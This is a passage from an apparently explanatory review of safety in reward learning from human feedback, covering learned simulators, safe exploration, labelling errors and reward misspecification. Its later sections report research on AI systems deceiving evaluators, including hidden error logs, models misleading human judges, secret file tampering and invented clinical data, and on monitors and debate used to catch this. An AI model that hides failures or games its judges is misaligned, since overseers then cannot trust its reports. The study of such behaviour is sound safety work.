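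Both positions can be right. Recordings of near-unsafe states can replace recordings of the unsafe states themselves if the agent can detect the danger in advance and has room to avoid it. Recordings of an unsafe state seem much more useful if the agent has to get out of it. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not test their advice by removing the grass from their recordings, so we don't know how much worse their agent would have done without it.

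A strip beside the ditch would protect the robot in the same way, but if the strip and the corridor are both half a metre wide, the robot can no longer use the corridor.

Some dangers have no intermediate states between safety and failure. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe while the gripper is closed, but almost as soon as the gripper opens, the cup can no longer be saved. Even a careful person therefore couldn't record the danger without dropping the cup, and an expert would have no state in which to label the robot as too close.

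The designers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the simulator generalises to porcelain. This seems promising for cups, because plastic and porcelain fall in much the same way and the expert already knows that porcelain breaks, so the simulator only has to show the cup leaving the gripper. Alternatively, the robot might stay close enough to recorded behaviour that it never considers opening its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues caution that staying close to recorded behaviour would not always work, since in their arena the blocks stood on the way to the apples and the agent had to learn to avoid them.

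### Fewer recordings and different roads

Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped at 600 recordings because the average prediction error was no longer falling. To test the effect of a much worse simulator, they also trained one on 25 recordings and another on 10. For each, a person drove in the simulator and answered the same number of questions as before.

With 25 recordings, the simulator could barely reproduce bends. The agent still drove surprisingly well and lost much less with safety reasons than without them. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the agent had learned to stay on the road and avoid the grass, which also works in bends. Replanning every 4 steps probably helped too. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. The game with obstacles generally needed more recordings.

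This is encouraging for common dangers such as grass, which borders the road throughout the game and so appears often even in 25 recordings. But if a hazard appeared in one recording in a hundred, a random selection of 25 would miss it 78% of the time. Missing it would hardly change the average prediction error, because that average covers every frame and the hazard appears in very few.

More data does not remove every error. In a separate test, Rahtz and colleagues trained simulators on up to 100,000 recordings of random behaviour. Quality improved smoothly with more data, but the simulator trained on the largest dataset still produced some of the same artefacts. They suspect the network's design was the bottleneck.

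A simulator can also become wrong when the world changes after training. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the racing game without retraining anything and described the results in words.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Driving the track clockwise | The car still drove successfully |
| Wider road | Little loss |
| Narrower road | Without reasons, the car left the road unless the researchers retuned the planner; with reasons, it tried to stay on |
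| Very sharp bends | Mostly the same, and the car with reasons sometimes stopped |
| Larger car | Slightly worse driving, with reasons still an advantage |
| New colour for the grass or the road | Still competitive |
| New colours for both | Much worse |

The larger car is the clearest test of wrong dynamics, because it responds differently to the same steering and acceleration. The change of colours probably exposed a weakness in the reward model instead. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger, so it could no longer rank the plans when both colours were gone. They propose collecting a few more recordings and comparisons after a small change, or varying colours and lighting in the recordings from the start.

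### Planning with several simulators

None of these agents could detect when its simulator's predictions had little data behind them. One remedy is to train several simulators on the same recordings and compare their predictions, which tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ elsewhere. ReQueST already used disagreement between reward networks to choose questions, but that disagreement reflects uncertainty about what the expert wants rather than about the dynamics, such as how slippery the floor is.

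Suppose four simulators predict that the robot never slips in the corridor and a fifth predicts a 4% chance. The average is 0.8%, so a planner with a 1% limit would accept the corridor. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a plan to respect the limit in every simulator, so their planner would reject the corridor. In two simulated balancing tasks, their method stayed within its safety limit throughout learning, while a version that planned with only the average model broke the limit in both.

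Their guarantee needs at least one sampled simulator to be within some small distance ζ of the true dynamics. The limit on expected total cost must then be tighter than the real one by

Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C / σ

where n is the number of dimensions of the state, T is the length of an episode, C is the highest cost of a step and σ measures the random noise in the dynamics. For one dimension, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 and a σ of 0.1, Δ is 100,000 times ζ. To keep Δ below 0.01, one simulator would have to be accurate to within one ten-millionth.

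Drawing a simulator that accurate can take many attempts. If each simulator has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 give a 95% chance that at least one is. But the proof's lower bound on each simulator's chance shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the bound is 1% for one dimension, it is 10⁻²⁰ for ten, and the theorem requires about 3 · 10²⁰ simulators for the same 95% chance. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the evidence for safety then comes from their experiments instead of the theorem.

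A limit on expected cost also permits occasional falls. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for an agent that is never reset. Under all dynamics that still fit the data, every plan must respect the constraints at each step and end in a region known to be safe. Under this rule, the robot could enter the corridor only as far as it was guaranteed to be able to back out.

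The robot can still learn, because the method picks one of these plans that would reach an informative place under at least one plausible version of the dynamics. If the robot gets there, it gathers the intended data. If it ends up somewhere else, the difference shows which predictions were wrong. The method cannot discover a safe route if learning about it would require trying routes that might be unsafe.

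*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, the agent adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. Suppose the cost so far is zero, the budget is 0.01, the predicted chance of a fall is 0.004, and the penalty for uncertainty is 0.01. The total of 0.014 exceeds the budget, so the agent follows the cautious policy. Once more data has reduced the penalty to 0.003, the total is 0.007 and the agent may take the action.

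On a real remote-controlled race car, this method roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout learning. Vignola and colleagues' method also stayed within its limit on a real car. These tests were short and involved one kind of vehicle, but they show that planning for uncertainty can work outside a simulator.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest acceptable ones. In simulation, the filter gets a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and predictable, and a large penalty for entering either a failure state or a region where the simulators' predictions are too uncertain. It therefore learns to avoid places with no recorded data as well as known hazards. As the agent collects data, the predictable region grows and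 the filter allows more actions. On a balancing task and a simulated walking robot, the agent failed at least 100 times less often during training than with the comparison methods, not counting any failures during the initial data collection.

| Method | What it assumes about safety and the dynamics | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vignola and colleagues | Known cost function, known bound on the first model's error, and a policy that is safe for all dynamics within that bound | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability |
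| Wendl and colleagues | A safe starting policy, reliable uncertainty estimates, and known limits on how sharply dynamics, reward and cost change | The same |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Known constraints, a safe region to start from, and known bounds on the noise and on how irregular the dynamics are | Constraints respected at every step, with high probability |
| Eisele and colleagues | A known set of failure states and initial recordings | No proof for the real environment; safety carries over only where the simulator is accurate |

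Vignola and colleagues write that safety is generally an ill-posed goal without prior knowledge, which agrees with the Heaven or Hell example. The assumptions matter most where all the simulators make the same mistake. Five simulators trained on dry-weather recordings may all predict a dry floor when it is wet, and their agreement would then be misleading. The theorems exclude this by assuming a correct bound on the error. If a wet floor differs from a dry one by more than the bound allows, the guarantee no longer applies.

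### When the reward is unknown too

The theorems in these papers do not cover an agent that has to use an expert's comments to learn which states are unsafe. Wendl and colleagues' practical version learns the reward and the cost, but not from comments.

The methods for handling uncertain dynamics work regardless of where the definition of danger comes from, so designers could use a classifier trained on the expert's labels. With five simulators and four classifiers, a cautious planner would accept a plan only if it was classified as safe under all 20 combinations. If the simulators' guarantee fails with probability at most 1% and the classifiers' with probability at most 2%, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most 3%. But nobody has justified such a bound for a neural network trained on a few hundred comments.

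The combination would at least show the designers what data to collect next. If the simulators' predictions differ on whether the robot will slip, the designers need more recordings, and more labels from the expert wouldn't help. If the simulators all predict a slip but the classifiers' outputs differ on whether it matters, the designers should ask the expert.

A safe fallback is also easier to find than a complete reward function. In the robot's building, it could be the detour, which people have already recorded. But the expert has to confirm that the fallback is safe, and the robot has to be able to reach it from wherever it is.

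### When the simulation is real

ReQueST simulates accidents on purpose, and DROPJ asks a person to drive onto the grass. Both are harmless only while the actions stay inside the simulator.

If somebody mistakenly connects a program meant to try out falls in the simulator to the real robot, the robot could drive into a real ditch while everyone believes the test is simulated. The simulator is meant to produce pictures like those from the robot's camera, so the pictures alone may not reveal the mistake, and designers should not rely on the agent to notice it. A program that tries out simulated falls should have no connection to the robot's motors.

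## What if the expert misses the danger or labels it wrongly?

Even a perfect simulator helps little if the expert labels a dangerous state as safe. Rahtz and colleagues write that ReQueST assumes people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider region around it. Every method that learns about danger from a person's comments shares this assumption in some form. Kazantzidis and colleagues list the need for capable users as one of their method's few weaknesses.

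An expert can fail to recognise the ditch in the robot's building for several reasons. Leaves may hide it completely in the clip. The expert may see it but not know what it is. The clip may end before the robot falls, so the expert has to predict the fall and may get it wrong because of false beliefs about the dynamics. Or the expert may not be paying attention after hours of similar clips.

### Wrong answers

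Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by changing some of the annotators' answers and retraining the reward models. In the ordinary racing game, they first changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. The agent trained with safety reasons lost some return, but its time on the grass stayed close to the minimum. The agents trained without reasons got much worse. A wrong answer about a safe pair can move the label only between 0.25 and 0.75 when reasons are included, but from 1 to 0 when they are not.

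They then changed answers about pairs in which at least one car was unsafe, and every method eventually broke down. The agent trained with reasons was somewhat resistant to error rates of up to 10%, as measured by its time on the grass, but it broke down beyond 15%.

The two results differ less in the number of wrong answers than in percentages, because about three quarters of the answered pairs contained an unsafe clip. If the 500 comparisons used for training had the same mix, 60% of the safe pairs would be about 72 wrong answers, and 15% of the dangerous pairs would be about 57.

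The loss function helps explain why errors about danger do so much harm. If the expert mistakes the unsafe clip for the safe one in 10% of similar pairs, the average label falls from 1 to 0.9, and the best-fitting reward gap falls from infinity to 2.20. The gap is 1.73 at an error rate of 15% and 1.10 at 25%, where it is no larger than the gap for an ordinary preference. Even a few random mistakes therefore remove much of the priority the label of 1 was meant to give safety.

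All of these errors were random, whereas an expert who doesn't recognise a danger gets it wrong every time. Suppose 1% of the dangerous clips show a ditch under leaves, and the expert calls every one of those ditch clips safe. The overall error rate is far below 10%, but everything the reward model has learned about such ditches is wrong. The racing agent's tolerance of random errors is therefore no evidence that it would tolerate consistent ones.

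### What the annotators agreed on

The second annotator's answers give some idea of how often people make such mistakes when no one has altered their answers. The table leaves out the 172 pairs that both annotators skipped.

| | Pairs with an unsafe clip | Safe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both gave the same answer | 287 | 75 |
| They gave different answers | 6 | 22 |
| Only one of them answered | 32 | 6 |

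When both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the dangerous pairs and 23% of the safe pairs. This is reassuring because disagreeing about which of two safe cars drove better does little harm to safety.

But these rates leave out every pair that either annotator found too unclear to answer. The two gave the same answer to only 362 of the 600 pairs, or 60%. If they had been forced to answer every pair and had disagreed on half of the 210 that at least one of them skipped, their disagreement rate would have been 22% instead of 7%, but the real figure is unknown.

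The debatable cases included cars that drifted towards the grass and quickly corrected, or drove very close to it. The annotators' answers about these cases determine where the reward model puts the boundary between safe and unsafe. The second annotator seems to have treated most cars at the edge of the road as safe, while the first called them unsafe or skipped them. The agent trained on the second annotator's answers approached the edge slightly more often, which did no harm in the game but would be worrying on a road beside a cliff.

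Agreement also isn't accuracy. Two people who look at the same pile of leaves will probably agree that the floor is safe.

### Catching mistakes

Kazantzidis and colleagues also propose an automatic check. The designers first train several reward models on a set of answers they know to be correct. For each new comparison, the program calculates the average and standard deviation of the models' predictions. It accepts the expert's answer if the answer is close to the average and the standard deviation is small. Otherwise it returns the comparison to the expert for another look. With both thresholds at 0.1, for example, the program accepts an answer of 1 only if the average prediction is at least 0.9 and the standard deviation is at most 0.1.

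In a preliminary test on deliberately corrupted answers, thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 caught debatable answers without constantly prompting the expert. Clear oversights were easy to detect even with high thresholds.

This check should work well for lapses of attention, because a lapse contradicts the expert's other answers. It can't find a danger the expert consistently misses. If the expert has always called leaf-covered ditches safe, the models will predict "safe" too, and the program will accept the label. The program may also flag the first correct warning about a new danger as a mistake, so the expert must be able to overrule it.

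Preventing lapses would be better. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' work as extremely monotonous, and in one round of feedback a slow interface gave the contractors mild motion sickness. They recommend good pay, plenty of breaks, and many people working short sessions instead of a few working long ones. Designers could also mix in simulated clips of known dangers to measure how often the expert misses one. An expert who catches all 50 such clips probably misses fewer than 6% of dangers of that kind (with 95% confidence), but this again doesn't measure how often the expert misses dangers that the designers don't know about.

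### Rewarded for looking good

If the expert can't see everything, paying more attention won't help. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed how this limited view affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns a reward from people's comparisons and then trains an agent to maximise it. In their model, the agent sees the full state, but the person sees only an observation O(ξ) of each trajectory ξ. The person forms a belief B about what happened and compares the returns they expect under that belief.

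The learner wrongly assumes that the person saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) · G(ξ′),

where the sum runs over the trajectories ξ′ that the person considers possible. This is how good the trajectory looks, and the agent learns to maximise it instead of the true return G.

In their main example, an agent installs a driver and can then try to install a second piece of software. The person sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the agent can suppress error messages. So if the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the person considers these equally likely and dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one.

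| What happened | True return | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| The second failed and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| The second failed and the agent hid it | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If the second installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns, and appears to earn, 0.5 · 11 − 0.5 · 4 = 3.5 on average. An agent that hides its errors earns only 3.0 but appears to earn 0.5 · 11 − 0.5 · 2 = 4.5, so training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the person overestimates the agent by more than they would overestimate the best policy, and the agent looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

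A more suspicious person can stop the agent from hiding errors, but may cause *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real reward so that the person underestimates its reward by less. With these rewards, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the person thinks that at least five in six such logs conceal a failure. Suppose the person thinks nine in ten do, and the second installation succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should stop after the driver and earn 1, but the person would estimate the reward for stopping as 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 5 = −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging earns an average of 0.1 · 11 − 0.9 · 4 = −2.5, which the person estimates correctly, so training favours a probable failure over a sensible decision to stop.

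Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, while the truly best policy doesn't look best. The trained policy then looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the person must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The result doesn't imply that partial observation always does harm, since the best policy may also look best.

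Cameras create the same problem for robots. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. In the apple arena, the contractors saw what the agent saw, so they couldn't see an edge behind it. The planner considered only plans that turned first and then moved forwards, which kept the agent from backing off the platform. The racing game is easier to judge because its camera is overhead.

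### Correcting for what the expert didn't see

If the learner knew what the person believed after each observation, it could interpret their comments correctly. In four small tests with a simulated person, a learner with this knowledge found the best policy three times, and the ordinary learner never did. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine the answer. In the fourth test, the informed learner still chose to hide errors.

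It did so because the feedback lacked some information altogether. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the person considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the value of the other changes none of their answers. Redistributing reward over next states creates the same kind of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, and more comparisons don't resolve it in either setting.

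Nobody has a belief about every detail of a trajectory, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. If the learner knows the person believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can credit grasping instead of hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about the observations span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can actually occur. This condition is hard to meet for dangers. If no clip ever makes the expert suspect a ditch under the leaves, the learner can't tell from their comments how bad it would be to fall into one, unless hidden ditches always come with something the expert does notice. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

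The learner's view may be incomplete too. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) studied a learner that must infer hidden states with an imperfect model of the dynamics. Their bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that shrinks as people answer more comparisons and another that depends on the model's errors, so more feedback can't make up for a bad model.

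Their proof requires

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the distributions over next states overlap for the two least similar states, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6. But two robots at opposite ends of a building can't reach the same place in one step, so κ_P is zero and the condition fails. The result seems better suited to broad hidden states, such as what a user intends, than to positions in a building.

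### Later harm and long tasks

An expert can see everything in a clip and still misjudge what will happen next. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from partial observation and proposes showing the person a simulation of the consequences before asking for feedback. A robot can do this with a learned simulator. The clips in the racing game showed only about 0.6 seconds of driving, and those in the apple arena about 0.8 seconds. Longer clips would show more of the consequences, but they take longer to judge and let the simulator's errors build up more.

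Some tasks are too long or too difficult to judge even when all the evidence is available. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a language model's output was correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for question answering and 18.3% for programming, although the researchers had not tried to train a misleading model. This is the clearest evidence with real people that training on their judgments can make those judgments less reliable.

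### Tampering that nobody can see

Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognise danger in the tasks designers currently care about. They doubt this will stay true for tampering, because a future system might interfere with its own reward in ways that are harmful because people can't recognise them.

In their own experiment, the contractors only had to follow a written rule about the red blocks. Designers can write such a rule for any visible channel they know about, even if the annotators don't understand its purpose, but not for a channel that nobody has thought of. Lang and Forré cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a language model secretly altered a file so that the simulated evaluator believed a checklist was complete.

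The agent may also influence what the person sees. Lang and colleagues leave this out of their analysis, though they give the example of a system that manages someone's money and falsely reports that the money is growing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a more general model, in which the assistant's actions can directly affect what the person observes. In ReQueST and DROPJ, the agent can't alter a real camera while the expert judges simulated clips, but the expert would still have to recognise tampering in those clips. If they can't, it seems safer to keep the agent away from the observation channel than to rely on labels.

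### Helping the expert judge

The usual remedy is to help the expert. This is part of scalable oversight, the general problem of supervising systems whose work people can't fully evaluate on their own. The simplest way to help is to show the expert more. Lang and colleagues urge developers to let evaluators see everything where possible, and mention combining a few judgments based on full information with many that are easier to collect. For a robot, this could mean adding a second camera or a map, but a learned simulator can only show such views if the recordings include them.

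AI systems can also point out problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent flaws. This may be acceptable for safety, because a false alarm usually slows the agent's progress, whereas a missed danger can cause irreversible harm.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which still left them wrong 42% of the time. The questions were very different from spotting grass, but a reward model trained on dangerous pairs with that many errors would probably be useless. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so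 this is no evidence that the benefit carries over. For weaker AI judges, the effect ranged from significant gains to losses.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more optimistic view of using debate to produce reward labels for a stronger model's answers. It also cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

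*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to expose deception. The monitor reads the agent's whole trajectory, including the parts that the ordinary evaluator doesn't see, and a separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations. Each confirmed accusation rewards the monitor and penalizes the agent. In the installation example, a perfect monitor would catch the error-hiding agent in half of its attempts. A penalty above 2 would then lower that agent's apparent return from 4.5 to below the 3.5 of the agent that logs its errors.

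Li and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, neither the agent nor the monitor gains by deceiving, even if the verifier makes mistakes. The proof requires the verifier's expected score to always be off by less than half the reward for a correct accusation. In tests on small language models, their method reduced deception 26% more than the best alternative in a role-playing task and raised the rate of success without deception by up to 39.8% in two other tasks. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

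This is promising for the hidden installation error, because the full record contains the failure even though the user doesn't see it. It would help less with the ditch under the leaves. The verifier accepts only accusations that the trajectory supports, so the recordings must contain some evidence of the ditch.

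## Why can an accurate reward model still lead to bad behaviour?

Even if every comment is correct and the simulator is good, the agent can still behave badly, because designers measure a reward model's accuracy on the states in their data, while the planner searches for the states with the highest predicted reward. A model that misjudges one state in a thousand is 99.9% accurate, but if that state is the ditch and the model scores it above the goal, the robot will head for the ditch.

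*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models, which developers often train against an automatic judge because expert judgements are too expensive to collect at scale. In the paper's simplest example, a bad behaviour has a true reward of −1, but the judge gives it a positive score γ. All other behaviours have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. Before training, the bad behaviour has probability ε. Training multiplies its odds by exp(βγ), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

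If ε is 0.001 and γ is 1, the judge is wrong about one output in a thousand, and its mean squared error is only 0.004. The table shows what happens as the pressure rises.

| Pressure β | Probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 95.7% |

A planner that always takes the plan with the highest predicted reward applies unlimited pressure, so it would choose the bad behaviour every time.

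### When low training error is enough

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · V.

V is the variance of the reward model's error on the labelled data. C, the coverage factor, is roughly the largest ratio between how often the trained agent does something and how often the labelled data contain it. The exact definition also includes agents trained on mixtures of the learned and the true reward. The regret is how much worse the agent scores than one trained on the true reward, where both scores include a penalty for moving away from the agents' original behaviour.

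If the labels in the β = 10 example come from the agent's original behaviour, V is 0.004, which looks excellent. But C is 957, because the bad behaviour goes from 0.1% of the data to 95.7% of what the agent does. The bound is about 19, and the actual regret is about 1.6. If half the labelled examples had shown the bad behaviour, C would have been only 2, and the same mistake would have given a V of 1. The designers would have seen an error 250 times as large and could have corrected it before training the agent.

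Low training error therefore limits regret only if the data cover what the agent will do after training. If the data never contain some behaviour, C has no upper limit and the theorem gives no guarantee. This idea predates reward learning from comments, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) traces it to work from 2003 onwards on how prediction errors grow when an agent plans from recorded data.

### Dangers that careful people avoid

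Unsafe states are a bad case for this theorem, because competent people stay out of them. Suppose one frame in 100,000 was recorded in the ditch, and the reward model gives every such frame +1 instead of −10. These errors add only about 0.001 to the mean squared error. If the planner then spends 1% of its time in the ditch, it is there 1,000 times as often as the people in the data were. More skilful people would enter the ditch even less often, which would lower the average error but make the coverage worse.

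The reward model depends on which situations the labelled clips cover, and these can differ from the situations in the recordings used to train the simulator. In DROPJ's simulator, a person drove onto the grass on purpose, which made unsafe clips common among the comparisons. The reward model therefore had plenty of evidence about grass, but it would have had none about a danger that the driver didn't think of.

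### Choosing what to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which means labelling mostly what the model would produce after training against the flawed judge, with extra weight on the model's rarer outputs. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is within a certain distance of the judge's scores, an assumption designers usually can't check.

In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model judged how complete the notes were. Because the judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, the first model could score well by inventing them. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes and then trained the first model. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the first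 model's ordinary output, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, provided the labels and measured the results.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the judge to reward agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer. Training against this judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate was 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 samples with the envelope and more than 14,000 without it. The ratio of about 31 is close to the theory's prediction of 1/ε, or 32. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment shows how quickly each method finds a known kind of error, but not how common such errors are.

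### What regularisation buys

Regularisation here means penalising the agent for moving away from some base behaviour. In the example above, a stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller β. If the judge's scores span a range of 1, training can make a behaviour at most exp(β) times as common as before, which is about 148 times for β = 5. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) makes the general point that such a penalty rules out policies far from the base policy and so keeps the coverage factor bounded.

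Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for agents that act over many steps. Let c be the correlation between the learned and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If both gains are in standard deviations of their own reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (predicted gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)).

χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the new frequency of each state and action divided by the old one, minus 1. When c is 0.9, an agent that doubles its time in some state from 1% to 2% and changes nothing else has a penalty term of about 0.04. If its time in the state instead rises from 0.1% to 50%, the penalty term is about 6.9, so the predicted reward must rise by more than 6.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees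 any real improvement. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that enters states the base policy never visits.

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the agent's actions instead of changes in the states it reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on changes in actions can give such a guarantee over many steps. Suppose the robot takes 100 steps beside the ditch, and its new policy gives it a 1% chance of stepping in each time. Its action probabilities are almost the same as before, but it now has a 63% chance of falling in.

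Both penalties were tested on simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In traffic control, for example, the agent was rewarded for a high average speed, so its cars blocked the slip roads to keep the motorway traffic flowing freely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
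| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

For a language model that answers a single prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, so the last column only compares two formulas for the penalty. The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which a designer would find harder to pick without knowing the true reward.

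The penalty prevented most of the harm, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. Similarly, a robot that stays close to what careful people do would avoid the ditch even if its reward model gave the ditch a high reward, but it would also miss safe shortcuts that nobody had taken.

### Learning from the wrong cue

A reward model can also be right about nearly everything in the data for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of several simulated tasks. A program made the comparisons from the true reward, so they contained no mistakes. The reward models did very well on new comparisons, but the agents trained with them did badly.

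| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the bad behaviour higher than the successful agents' behaviour, so the training algorithm didn't cause the problem. In the feeding task, the bad behaviour scored 277, compared with 124 for the successful agents.

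The feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the data, the spoon approached from the front. A reward for being close to the mouth and a reward for moving as far as possible towards the back of the head rank positions 30, 10 and 0 centimetres in front of the mouth in the same order. But if the spoon moves on to 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the first reward falls while the second keeps rising. The reaching arm spun very fast because high speed happened to coincide with high reward in the data.

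Tien and colleagues then looked at what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model just misused it. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent given the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. So an input the agent doesn't need in order to act may still be essential for learning the reward.

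One of their simulated users skipped every comparison in which both trajectories were poor. The reward model trained on this user's answers had at least as high a test accuracy as one trained on a perfect user's answers, but the agent performed far worse. DROPJ may have the same problem, because its annotators skipped some pairs in which both cars were on the grass.

Test accuracy was generally a poor guide to behaviour. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. One test compared the reward functions of a larger and a smaller network with the true one, using a standard measure of distance. The larger network's was closer on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states that the trained agent visited (0.707 against 0.598).

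More data did help in a simple running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With enough comparisons, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. The danger seems greatest when the true reward combines many inputs and a simpler cue fits the data nearly as well.

An agent can make a similar mistake even with the correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of fetching it.

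### The colour test

Kazantzidis and colleagues suspected that the reward model of DROPJ's racing agent relied on the colours grey and green as cues, because the agent drove much worse only when the road and the grass both changed colour.

Suppose the reward model adds 1 for grey under the car and subtracts 1 for green. On the normal track, road scores 1 and grass scores −1. Changing the colour of only one of them would do little harm, because the road would still score higher. If the grass turns blue, it scores 0 and the road still scores 1. If the road turns blue, it scores 0 and the grass still scores −1. If both turn blue, both score 0, and the planner has no reason to prefer either. With a green road and grey grass, the planner would steer the car onto the grass, though nobody tested this.

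Tests on ordinary tracks can't reveal the problem, because the colours and the danger always appear together there. On a real road, snow could hide both cues at once.

The reward model may not be the only cause. Its input is the simulator's compressed version of the picture, and the simulator's training data didn't include the new colours either. Varying the colours in the recordings, as Kazantzidis and colleagues propose, should remove this particular cue, but designers can only vary properties that they suspect of causing problems.

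### Showing the expert the highest-scoring behaviour

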